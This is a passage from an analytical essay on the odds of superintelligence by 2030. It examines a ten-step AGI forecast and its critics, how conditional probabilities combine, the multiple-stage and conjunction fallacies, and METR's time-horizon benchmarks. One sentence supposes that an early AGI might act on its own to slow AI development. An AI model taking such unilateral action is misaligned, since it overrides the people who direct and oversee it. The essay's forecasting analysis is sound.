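| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The steps don't have to be very unlikely to produce such a low figure. Ten steps at 58% each would give the same result, and ten at 79% would give only 10%. Most of the reduction comes from learning speed, running cost and the supply of chips and power, which multiply to about 3%, while the other seven steps multiply to about 14%.

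Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so it differs from what the authors would expect otherwise. For example, they think investors would build chip factories and power plants much faster if AGI were on its way, and without that assumption their 46% would be much lower. They give higher estimates of the risks of war and regulation for the same reason. A country that saw a rival about to gain such a technology might attack, and people who feared for their jobs would press governments to regulate it.

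### What each step requires

The 60% estimate for algorithms reflects a history of slow progress on problems that looked easier than AGI. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would obviously outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Seven years later there was a shortage of radiologists. The OpenWorm project had tried for a decade to simulate a worm with 302 neurons and still couldn't make it crawl or eat. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that current algorithms lack something fundamental, but think researchers will probably find it with two decades of growing effort.

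The learning step requires AGI to learn jobs faster than people do. People need 20 to 30 years to master many skilled jobs because each attempt builds on the result of the one before. An AI cook that refines a soufflé after every attempt can't bake a hundred in sequence much faster than a person can. If AGI arrived in the late 2030s and learned at a human pace, it would miss the deadline. Developers could shorten the process with simulations, huge records of people at work, or many copies that pool their experience. The paper is skeptical that these methods would cover nearly every job in time.

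They give their lowest probability to the cost condition, and they base it on the human brain, which they estimate performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. The best AI chip of 2023 managed perhaps 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and might cost $2.50 an hour at scale, so matching a brain would take 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. The cost must fall about 100,000-fold. They expect better hardware to supply a factor of 10 to 100, and the rest would have to come from AGI that needs far less computation than a brain. They don't know how much computation AGI will need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten ranges, from a tiny fraction of one brain to many thousands of brains.

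AGI would need robots because so much human work is physical. A robot that lasted 20,000 hours could cost at most $200,000 if it were to add no more than $10 to the cost of each hour of work. If AGI did a tenth of the world's work and most of that work were physical, factories would have to make about 40 million robots a year. The estimate for chips and power also assumes that AGI does a tenth of the world's work. The authors consider seven levels of need, which they treat as equally likely, and think supply would almost certainly meet the lowest and almost certainly fall short of the highest. Averaged across all seven, the chance that supply meets the need is 46%.

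The last five steps are about interruptions. An expensive early AGI might advise people to slow development, or act to slow it. A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's AI chips. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" puts the chance of a severe depression within 20 years at about 10%, and the chance that one would delay AGI past 2043 at 50%. This gives a 5% risk of such a delay, and so a 95% chance of avoiding it. According to the paper, a delay of a few years could be enough, because if transformative AGI does arrive by 2043, it will probably arrive near the end of the period.

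### Superintelligence inside a data centre

The short forecasts concern what AI can do, whereas transformative AGI, the event Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast, depends on how much of the world's work AI does. They say, for example, that an AI as intelligent as people that writes well-cited scientific papers but costs too much for general use would fall short of transformative AGI, as would an expensive superhuman AGI. A company could therefore have superintelligence in a data centre in 2030, and their forecast could still be right in 2043.

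Superintelligence in a data centre doesn't require robots, and the paper invites readers who think robots unnecessary to set that step to 100%. The price limit becomes much looser, since an AI company might pay far more than $25 for an hour of work by something better than its best researcher. Price still matters, because the argument for an intelligence explosion relies on running very many copies. The company also needs enough chips and power to train the system and run those copies, but not enough to do a tenth of the world's work.

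The learning step matters less for AI research, where experiments run on computers and the results are data. It matters more when the definition requires expertise in every field, because some fields depend on slow experience outside the lab. The algorithms and the five kinds of interruption still matter.

Setting the probabilities for robots and running cost to 100% raises the overall estimate from 0.4% to about 4%. Also setting chips and power to 100% raises it to 9%, and then doing so for learning speed raises it to 23%. That 23% is the product of the two remaining probabilities, 60% for algorithms and 38% for avoiding all five interruptions.

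Both remaining figures cover the 20 years to 2043, so the 23% isn't a forecast of superintelligence by 2030. Researchers have less time to develop the algorithms by 2030, and superintelligence requires more capable ones. There is also less time for interruptions. If the authors' estimated risk of interruption were spread evenly over the 20 years, the chance of avoiding all five for four years would be about 82%. Their estimates of rare disasters are therefore weak evidence against a short forecast. Most of the disagreement would be about whether AI can become good enough by 2030, and they give no probability for that.

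### Critics and the authors' answers

The essay drew a long online discussion in 2023, in which Sanders answered many of the critics and repeatedly asked them to supply their own numbers. Several critics said the essay committed the multiple-stage fallacy, which means making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving them probabilities that are too low. The essay had already conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result, but said that it considered alternative routes and that its estimates were properly conditional.

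One critic objected that the steps weren't separate hurdles, because success in one could make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a more capable AI can work with less capable robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each one to be above average. If the quantities vary independently and symmetrically, the method gives 1 in 32 when the true chance is 1 in 2. Sanders answered that the probabilities were conditional and that the cost and supply estimates covered a wide range of computing needs. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because a conditional probability can be accurate for a step that isn't necessary.

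Sanders had a better reply on robots. He doubted that existing robot bodies could do most human jobs, even with a human-level mind in control. He argued that many people would happily operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet companies rarely employ them to do it.

Another critic noticed that the list included events that could derail progress but none that could speed it up again, such as an international race, an investment boom or scientific breakthroughs from an expensive early AGI. Giving each of these a 5% chance of getting a world that would otherwise miss the deadline to meet it raised the total probability from 0.4% to about 14%, and even 1% each raised it to about 3%. The critic conceded that if the other estimates were right, most such worlds would miss the deadline by decades and be hard to bring back on schedule. Sanders agreed that the forecast hadn't explicitly allowed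 for these events, and that including them was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

Sanders also acknowledged a possible problem with the estimate for war. A critic pointed out that Taiwan would matter much less if the world had massively expanded chip production, as an earlier step assumes. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might rely too much on where factories were in 2023.

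A critic also challenged the brain comparison. If driving uses about 1% of the brain, the paper's figures imply a self-driving car needs at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, but the critic put the computers in such cars at around 10¹⁴. Sanders called the argument excellent but was reluctant to change his estimate. He replied that the cars handled new places and unusual situations badly, and that general driving ability might need far more computing. He also said that lowering the estimate for the brain by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. Even at 36%, the final probability would be only 0.9%.

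Sanders thought the biggest disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself. OpenAI had about 400 employees by his count, and if AI did half their work, they could do the work of 800, which he didn't consider path-breaking. Even with free labour, researchers would be short of computing power for experiments. His critics expected automated research to arrive first and then help with chips, robots and everything else on the list. If they are right, the later steps become much easier once AI can do research, so the final probability depends far more on that one development than the table suggests.

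### The ten steps in late 2026

The record since 2023 partly tests some of these steps, most clearly the one about algorithms. In early 2026, the best public model had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, which is a reason to raise the 60% estimate, at least for work on a computer. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought reliability was one of the missing abilities, and a model that fails half the time on tasks of that length still lacks it. Success at programming is also weak evidence of success at "nearly all" valuable tasks.

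Nobody can know what it costs to run an AGI before one exists. But companies could hardly sell today's systems to ordinary customers if each copy cost $250,000 an hour, so the paper's estimate for the brain was a poor guide to the cost of work that AI can already do. This makes the paper's lower ranges of computing need more plausible, and it treated cheap AGI as possible in those ranges. The work that AI cannot yet do could still need much more computation.

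The evidence on learning is one-sided. AI has improved quickly at tasks that a computer can check. The authors would have expected this, since they attributed AI's mastery of chess and Go to fast, cheap feedback. Their doubts were about jobs in which feedback is slow or expensive. Sanders's examples were a chief executive, who builds relationships over years, and a swimming instructor, who can't practise on thousands of children at once. METR's measurements don't cover jobs like these.

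METR tentatively found no major bottleneck at Anthropic, but that doesn't show whether the world could supply enough chips and power for AI to do a tenth of all human work. Measurements of software also provide no evidence about robots.

The interruptions are the hardest to judge. AI progress has sped up since 2023, so nothing has derailed it yet, but the paper's figures also implied that an early derailment was unlikely. A 30% risk of a derailing war, spread evenly over 20 years, leaves about a 94% chance of getting through the first three and a half without one. The paper also predicted that the risks would rise as AGI came closer. The November 2026 calls for a pause, including one from a member of OpenAI's board, fit that prediction, though they are not regulation.

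Sanders said in 2023 that he would lower his estimate of the likelihood of AGI if self-driving taxis still struggled with crowded car parks in 2030, and raise it considerably if they could quickly learn the rules and signs of new countries by then.

### Five conditions for a short forecast

Newman's list and the ten steps overlap a good deal. Once the target is superintelligence in a data centre by about 2030, they reduce to five conditions:

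1. AI can carry out real research projects. Unless it can, progress depends on human researchers, and companies can't copy those.
2. AI research speeds itself up. If automated researchers add little because experiments still take as long and cost as much, superintelligence has to come from something like the ordinary pace of progress, which leaves little hope of a date three or four years away.
3. Ability extends to every field. A superhuman AI researcher with no other expertise wouldn't be superintelligent.
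4. Chips, power and money suffice. Companies must train the models, run many copies and pay for both before the return is certain.
5. No slowdown or shock intervenes. A deliberate pause, a war or a financial collapse could each use up the few years available.

The second condition is less strict than the others. If ordinary progress is fast enough, superintelligence could arrive by 2030 without much acceleration, so a forecast should assign this route some probability of its own. The fourth condition depends on the first three, because efficient algorithms reduce the need for chips and useful AI attracts money.

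A longer list could include a new breakthrough in algorithms, enough training data, and AI that companies trust to work without checking everything it does. But lacking these would mostly be a reason why AI might fail to do research or master other fields, which the list already covers, and counting them separately would make the forecast look less likely than it is. Newman's unexpected hurdles could affect any of the five conditions. Since nobody can say what they are, the best a forecaster can do is allow more time and less certainty for each condition.

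## How separate conditions combine into one probability and one date

Turning a list of conditions into a forecast requires estimating each condition and combining the estimates. Two people can agree on every estimate and still reach very different forecasts, because the result also depends on how the conditions affect one another. The rules for combining estimates are short, and most mistakes come from putting the wrong numbers into them.

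### The chain rule

The probability that several conditions all hold follows from the chain rule. For three conditions it is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Imagine 1,000 possible futures. A holds in 800 of them, B holds in 700 of those 800, and C holds in 630 of those 700. All three therefore hold in 630 of the 1,000 futures, or 63%. The rule gives the same answer, since 80% × 87.5% × 90% = 63%. The estimate for B counts only the futures in which A holds. The rule works for any number of conditions, in any order, however closely they are related.

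The probability that all the conditions hold is P(A) × P(B) × P(C) if they are independent, meaning that learning some of them hold doesn't change the probability of the others. Checking that each pair is independent isn't enough. For example, A could be heads on the first of two fair coin tosses, B heads on the second, and C the two tosses matching. Any two of these are independent, and each has a probability of 50%, so multiplying gives 12.5% for all three. The true figure is 25%, because two heads always match.

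Suppose again that each of the five conditions for a short forecast has an 80% chance of holding by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 33%. If nobody knows how they depend on one another, that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, each condition fails in 20. If all five fail in the same 20, all five hold in the other 80. If each fails in a different 20, every future contains one failure and the forecast never comes true.

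The probability that all the conditions hold can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. It is at least 100% minus the sum of their chances of failing, or at least zero if that sum is more than 100%. If five conditions each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is therefore between 75% and 95%. Whether the conditions depend on each other matters much less when each is nearly certain, but few people would consider the conditions for superintelligence by 2030 that likely.

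### When conditions share a cause

Some of the five conditions plausibly tend to hold or fail together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance that today's methods of building AI have a lot of progress left in them and a 25% chance that they are close to a limit. Each condition has a 95% chance of holding in the first case and a 35% chance in the second, and the conditions are independent within each case. The overall chance of each condition is still 80%, since 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%.

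The chance of all five is now 58%, almost all of it from the favourable case. The chain rule gives the same result one condition at a time:

| Condition | Probability if the earlier ones held | Probability that all have held so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI can carry out real research | 80% | 80% |
| AI research speeds itself up | 88% | 71% |
| Ability extends to every field | 92% | 65% |
| Chips, power and money suffice | 94% | 61% |
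| No slowdown or shock intervenes | 95% | 58% |

The probabilities in the middle column rise because each success is evidence that the methods can still produce a lot of progress. The chance that they can starts at 75%, then rises to 89% after one success and 96% after two. If AI instead turned out to be unable to do research by 2030, the chance of each remaining condition being met would drop from 80% to 46%.

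Dependence between the conditions can also lower their combined probability. Rapid research progress might frighten governments into stopping it, so a slowdown may be most likely when the other four conditions hold. Suppose the chance of avoiding a slowdown is 70% in that case but 96% otherwise, because governments have little reason to stop a technology that is falling short of expectations. The overall chance of avoiding a slowdown is still 80%, but the chance that all five conditions hold falls from 58% to 43%.

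The same five estimates of 80% have given combined probabilities of 33%, 58% and 43%. A sceptic who multiplies them and a forecaster who believes in a common cause may agree on the probability of each condition taken alone. They disagree about how much meeting the early conditions would raise the probability of meeting the later ones, and listing more conditions won't settle that.

### Silver's six stages

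Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the multiple-stage fallacy, the mistake that critics saw in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps. He argues that by splitting an outcome into enough stages, a determined person can make almost any outcome look improbable, including ones that later happen.

The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver wrote that Donald Trump would have to pass through six stages to win the Republican nomination for president: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (two early-voting states), winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives a little under 2%.

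By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

One in fifty events with a 2% chance should happen, so Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August 2015, when Trump's success would have surprised many people. The more likely mistake was to assume that Trump, after getting through four stages, would still have only even odds at each of the last two.

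Yudkowsky traces such mistakes to three errors. One is using the wrong probabilities. Silver was probably picturing Trump as he was in August 2015 trying to collect delegates, but he needed to picture a candidate who had just beaten most of his rivals. Forecasters who know the chain rule can still make this error, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

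This is difficult partly because a run of surprises should also raise a forecaster's trust in anyone who predicted them. Suppose a rival expected Trump to pass the first four stages. Once he has, the rival's view of the fifth deserves a lot of weight, even from a forecaster who still doesn't understand the rival's reasons. In August 2015, the forecaster would have had to imagine giving that much weight to a view that still looked mistaken.

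Another error is to treat a stage as necessary when it can be bypassed. Trump won enough delegates before the party convention, so he never had to win the convention fight that Silver expected in the endgame. Removing the endgame stage raises Silver's forecast only from 1.6% to 3.1%. Yudkowsky thought alternative routes weren't critical in Silver's case, though he had often seen people overlook them elsewhere.

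The remaining error comes from people's preference for middling probabilities. If an event is 90% likely and someone splits it into ten necessary stages, each stage needs a conditional probability of about 99% on average. Someone who never gives a stage more than 90% will get 35% at most. A motivated sceptic can always add more stages, and each one lowers the result.

Arbital suggests that people who have studied overconfidence are especially likely to set the probability of each stage too low. The market price in late March implied about an 80% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Without a market to support them, figures that high would have sounded rash to anyone who knew how often people's 90% predictions fail. But when a forecast multiplies many stages together, replacing every 90% with a safer-sounding 70% pushes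 the final probability much closer to zero.

Silver later explained that his early figures were "subjective odds", which he had turned into percentages without a formal statistical model (Morris, 2016, *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*). He said there was too little history to build one, because the present nomination process dates only from 1972. In early January 2016, he was still giving Trump a 12% or 13% chance.

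Looking back, Silver thought he should have started at 10–12%. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, by the election forecaster Sam Wang (2016), discusses this claim. Six stages give that result if each has a probability of 68–70%. Few readers would have objected strongly to either 50% or 70% for a stage like "winnowing", but raising all six stages from 50% to 68–70% increases the final probability six- to eightfold.

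Poor conditioning on the last two stages explains only part of this gap. Keeping Silver's 50% for each of the first four stages and using the market's 75% for the last two combined gives 4.7%, still well below 10%. If his later judgement was right, Silver must also have been too pessimistic about the early stages. Wang thinks clear signs had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver went beyond the data. To that extent, the forecast failed because of Silver's beliefs about Trump, and a single guess at the final outcome could have failed for the same reason.

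### The case for splitting a forecast up

Yudkowsky calls multiplying the probabilities of stages a "doomed methodology". He has never used it and advises others to avoid it, because even Silver couldn't make it work.

The programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman disagreed, partly because Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a future society could revive someone whose body or brain had been frozen after death. Kaufman answers the three charges in turn in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016).

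A footnote in Kaufman's original post explained that his probabilities were conditional. For instance, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business covered only the futures in which society hadn't already collapsed. He also gave a low probability to the risk that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a society able to do it would very likely have cheap, powerful computers. He agrees that nobody can fully imagine having watched all the earlier steps succeed, and he calls this a real drawback of the method and a reason to take its results less seriously.

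He says he looked for alternative routes and found none that mattered. Doctors might revive the frozen body directly instead of scanning the brain, but he put the chance of this below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the body from ice are so toxic. A long list of conditions is justified if the event needs all of them.

Kaufman admits that his first version had a problem with middling probabilities. Its many kinds of "other" failure added up to a 75% chance of failing. He corrected this in a later version, though Yudkowsky still regarded the method as a trick. Kaufman also denies having been a motivated sceptic. He says he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had reached a probability he chose in advance.

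Kaufman thinks splitting a forecast into steps generally helps, because a person guessing at one large, uncertain event has little to go on. Working through the steps also protects against the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects will take. His best evidence comes from businesses, which routinely estimate what share of people will complete each step towards a purchase. If 20% of a website's visitors put something in the basket and 25% of those go on to pay, then 5% of visitors buy. Kaufman says such estimates do much better than guesses at the overall rate.

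The comparison with a shop supports the arithmetic more than it supports forecasts of superintelligence. A shop can count thousands of visitors at each step, and it bases each percentage only on those who got that far, so it observes its conditional probabilities directly. There are no such data on how often a civilisation that has automated AI research goes on to build superintelligence, so forecasters have to imagine that case. Kaufman is right, though, that Silver's forecast and Kaufman's own post are too few examples to show whether the method usually fails, and he asks readers for more.

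The chain rule holds for any set of conditions, so a wrong answer means that at least one of the probabilities was wrong or that the event didn't need all the conditions. Calling an argument a multiple-stage fallacy therefore isn't enough to answer it. Someone who thinks Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% is far too low has to say which of their ten steps is unnecessary or which conditional probability should be higher, as the better critics did.

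### Too many routes

Alternative routes have arithmetic of their own, and it allows the opposite mistake. For two routes, the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Subtracting the chance that both routes work avoids counting those futures twice. With several routes, the chance that at least one works is no lower than the chance of the most likely route and no higher than the sum of all their chances.

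If an event could come about by seven independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the probability that at least one works is 52%. But people readily give 10% to something unlikely, and if the true chance of each route is 3%, the total is only 19%. Someone who wants an event to look likely can keep adding routes, just as a sceptic can make it look unlikely by adding stages. The critic who added accelerating events to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list found the total just as sensitive to the chance given to each.

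People rarely write this calculation down. More often they say there are many ways for something to happen and let the listener conclude that it probably will. The overestimate is harder to find when the calculation isn't written out.

An alternative to meeting a condition may also matter less than it seems. The clearest case among the five is research that speeds itself up, because ordinary progress might be fast enough without it. Suppose ordinary progress would suffice in a quarter of the futures where research fails to accelerate. That raises the chance of getting past this condition from 80% to 85%, and the chance of getting past all five, if they are independent, from 33% to 35%. Even removing the condition completely raises the overall chance to only 41%. The common cause in the earlier example raised the same 33% to 58%, so dependence is probably the first thing to check when looking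 for the biggest error in a list like this one.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier

The multiple-stage fallacy makes a conjunction look too unlikely, but psychologists have more often studied the opposite error. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls it the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. This is always wrong, whether or not the two are independent, because whenever both are true, each one is true.

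In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. The students then had to say whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. They apparently judged how well each statement fitted the description, which makes Linda sound like a feminist and not at all like a bank teller.

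The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked other students to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes less sense, and 82% still rated the combination higher. Training helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error. In a similar test about patients' symptoms, doctors made it 91% of the time on average.

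In a forecasting experiment in April 1982, one group of students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake.

Professional forecasters did no better. At a congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of the 115 participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. They asked the others how likely it was that both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations would happen that year. The first group's average was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group saw only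 one statement, so nobody could have taken a suspension of relations to mean a suspension without an invasion.

The invasion supplied a reason for the break. Tversky and Kahneman think that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely the two are together, and that the first probability, which is higher, raises their estimate of the second. Another of their problems supports this. In it, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when they asked about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, which removed the causal link.

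Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2030 a 40% chance, and a writer turns this into a story of causes and effects by adding which company gets there first, how its rivals respond, and what the government does. If each detail has a 70% chance given everything before it, the whole story has a probability of about 14%. The added details may make the story more convincing, but they cannot make it more probable. Yudkowsky gave this warning about futurists' detailed predictions, so he has criticised both overestimating and underestimating the probability of a conjunction.

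The story's low probability doesn't make its summary improbable. In this example, superintelligence by 2030 still has a 40% chance because it can also arrive through a different company, with different rivals and a different government policy. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of every event in *AI 2027* and gets a tiny number has shown that the story is very unlikely to come true exactly as written, which its authors never expected. To estimate the chance of superintelligence by 2030, the critic has to remove every detail that it doesn't require and multiply the probabilities of those that remain.

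Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of judging probability. A plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps makes a good story. Its failure may be just as probable, but that probability is spread over many unlikely accidents, none of which seems worth a story. Relying on scenarios therefore favours forecasts of an early date. Someone who corrects for this bias by listing every possible accident risks the multiple-stage fallacy.

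### Conditions that run side by side

A forecast of superintelligence needs a date as well as a probability, and the date depends on whether all the conditions are required and whether they can progress at the same time. If all are required and can progress together, superintelligence arrives when the slowest is met. If any one is enough, it arrives when the fastest is met. If each can begin only after the previous one is met, their durations add up.

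If three independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding by the end of 2028, the chance that all three hold by then is only 12.5%. For an even chance of all three, each needs a probability of 79%. If a forecaster gives each condition a 79% chance of holding by the end of 2032, the median date for the full set is 2032, although the median for each condition alone is 2028. With five conditions, each would need 87%, so the combined median would be later still.

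If any one of the three conditions is enough, the probability that at least one holds by the end of 2028 is instead 87.5%. That probability reaches 50% when each condition's own probability reaches about 21%, which may be several years earlier. A forecaster who confuses alternatives with requirements can therefore be wrong by many years, even with perfect estimates for each condition.

A common cause weakens both effects. If the same breakthrough determines when all three conditions are met, they are met together, so the chance of meeting all three by the end of 2028 is 50%, the same as the chance of meeting any one of them.

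### Stages that follow one another

When stages happen in sequence, a forecaster has to estimate how long each one takes after the previous one ends. Suppose each of three stages has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three, independently of the others. The table shows how much the arrangement of the stages matters.

| Arrangement | Finished within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Median |
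|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three is enough | 94% | 100% | 100% | 1 year |
| All three, starting together | 22% | 100% | 100% | 3 years |
| All three, one after another | 0% | 22% | 65% | 5 years |

Each stage most likely takes one year, which is also its median duration. These durations add up to three years, but the sequence finishes that quickly only if no stage is slow, which has a 22% chance. The median for the whole sequence is five years. A forecaster who assumes every stage will take its most likely time will usually predict too early a date, because a slow stage here adds two years and no stage can take less than one.

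The probability that a later stage meets a deadline should account for when the earlier stages are likely to finish, not just for the fact that they finish in time. Each stage in the table is certain to take no more than three years, so someone who considers the stages separately could give each one a 100% chance of meeting a three-year deadline, even though a stage that must wait for another has less than three years left when it starts. If AI became able to do research only in late 2029, that research would have very little time to speed itself up by 2030.

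A sequence of stages also widens the range of possible dates. One stage in the example takes between one and three years, so three in a row take between three and nine. If the stages are independent, slow and fast ones partly cancel out, and only 6% of futures take the full nine years. If a shared cause makes all three fast or all three slow, the sequence takes three years with a probability of 60% and nine years with a probability of 40%. The average is 5.4 years in both cases, but the shared cause lowers the median from five years to three. A forecaster who believes in a strong common cause should therefore assign more probability to both an early date and a very late one.

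Real durations can take many more than two values, so the AI Futures model combines its stages by simulation. As in the small example, its range of dates is wide because several uncertain quantities affect the total and some move it in the same direction.

The five conditions combine in different ways. In the usual argument, the first three, from research ability to expertise in every field, are met in sequence. Companies can raise money and build data centres at the same time, so resources delay superintelligence only if they take longer than the research. The absence of a slowdown or shock has to last for the whole period. If the chance of a serious interruption is 5% each year, the chance of avoiding one is 86% over three years and 70% over seven. A delay in the research therefore moves the date back and also makes an interruption more likely.

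### A test for a list of conditions

Anyone who meets a list of conditions with a probability at the end can check it with a few questions.

1. Could the event happen even if this condition failed? If so, the condition is only one route, and the estimate should include the others. If it is just a detail of a story, leave it out.
2. Does each probability assume that all the earlier conditions have held? Write down what people would have learned by then, and who would have predicted it, before estimating the next one.
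3. What could make several conditions hold or fail together? Compare the product with the probability of the least likely condition, which is the highest the answer can be. If the gap is wide, the argument depends on an assumption about dependence, and its author should defend that assumption.
4. Does the answer change when the list gets longer or shorter? Suppose "AI can carry out real research" gets 80% as one condition, but splitting it into five skills at 90% each gives 59%. The AI hasn't changed, so at least one of the estimates is wrong.
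5. Which conditions can progress at the same time, and which have to wait? Use the slowest date for conditions that run together, add durations for those in sequence, and use the earliest date where any one route is enough.
6. Does the final figure agree with a direct estimate of the whole event, made before doing the multiplication? If the two are far apart, find the condition responsible before trusting either.

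## First condition: AI that can carry out real research projects

In the usual argument for a short timeline, every later step depends on AI being able to do research. Researchers at AI companies already spend their days directing agents, which are AI models that use a computer's tools to work through a task on their own. The agents write code and run experiments, but a research project involves much more.

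OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building the code and data, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI's agents were doing more in every kind of work than at the start of the year, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text they produced.

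### Benchmark tasks and research projects

Suppose a company wants its model to make fewer mistakes with long documents. Nobody knows at the start how long the project will take or whether it is the right one. Somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, think of possible causes and choose one or two to test. The training run takes days. When the score improves, somebody has to notice that half the improvement came from an error in the test.

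A benchmark task begins after most of those choices. The instructions contain nearly everything the AI needs, and the task has no connection to any other work. METR's researchers have openly listed the differences between their tasks and real ones, and Witkin repeats the list in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves working with or against anyone else, few require the AI to use a scarce resource sparingly, and a mistake has severe consequences in very few.

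Witkin concludes that METR's graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. This is too strong for AI research, much of which is programming of the kind METR tests. But the list describes what is hard about the rest. Computing power is scarce in every AI company, and a mistake in a large training run can waste weeks of it.

METR also tried to measure how messy its tasks were, on a scale from 0 to 16. According to Second Thoughts, the main sets of tasks in its original study averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, outside the range METR measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents did worse on the messier tasks within that range. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying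 on automatic tests, which code can pass even if a colleague would refuse to use it.

### Where METR's horizons stand

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements using much longer tasks, some of them more open-ended, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for the main result, which is that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's best-known figures are for 50% success, so "finish" probably means finishing about half the time.

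The horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. The best public models in early 2026 had a 12-hour horizon at 50% success, but only about an hour and a half at 80% success in METR's risk report, with a margin of error from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. Metavert finds that the 80% horizon has been four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon across recent models. The two have grown at similar rates.

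METR gets both figures from one curve, which describes how success falls as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve is:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% success means odds of 4. For the early 2026 figures, h divided by t is 12 hours divided by 1.5 hours, or 8. Since 8 to the power of 2/3 is 4, β is 2/3, which determines the rest of the curve.

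| Success rate | Odds | Longest task on this curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 96 hours |
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 4 | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 44 seconds |

The bottom rows are only an illustration. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so it can't fit the long and short tasks separately. As a result, METR (2026) points out, if a model gets better at very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the estimated 80% horizon can go down even though the model hasn't become worse at anything.

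The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thinks the whole discussion sets too low a standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objected in May that reliability is the central problem with these systems and that a graph of 50% success doesn't address it. How much unreliability matters depends on how hard the work is to check. If a program can recognise a correct answer, a company can run four attempts at a task and keep one that works. With a 50% success rate and independent attempts, at least one will work 94% of the time. Without such a program, a person has to read all four. A ten-step project with an 80% chance of success at each step would finish without an error only 11% of the time, and the agent or a person would have to catch the errors in the other 89%.

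The longest horizons are also the least certain. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes, but by early 2026 the best models were passing some of the hardest ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein insisted that it was no exaggeration to call the measurement "extremely noisy".

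METR has also timed people on few of its longest tasks. The version of the test it introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for all but five were estimates. Changing the mix of tasks can by itself change the results substantially. When METR (2026) changed the mix, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. The longer tasks in the November version should help with the shortage of failures, but their lengths are also estimates.

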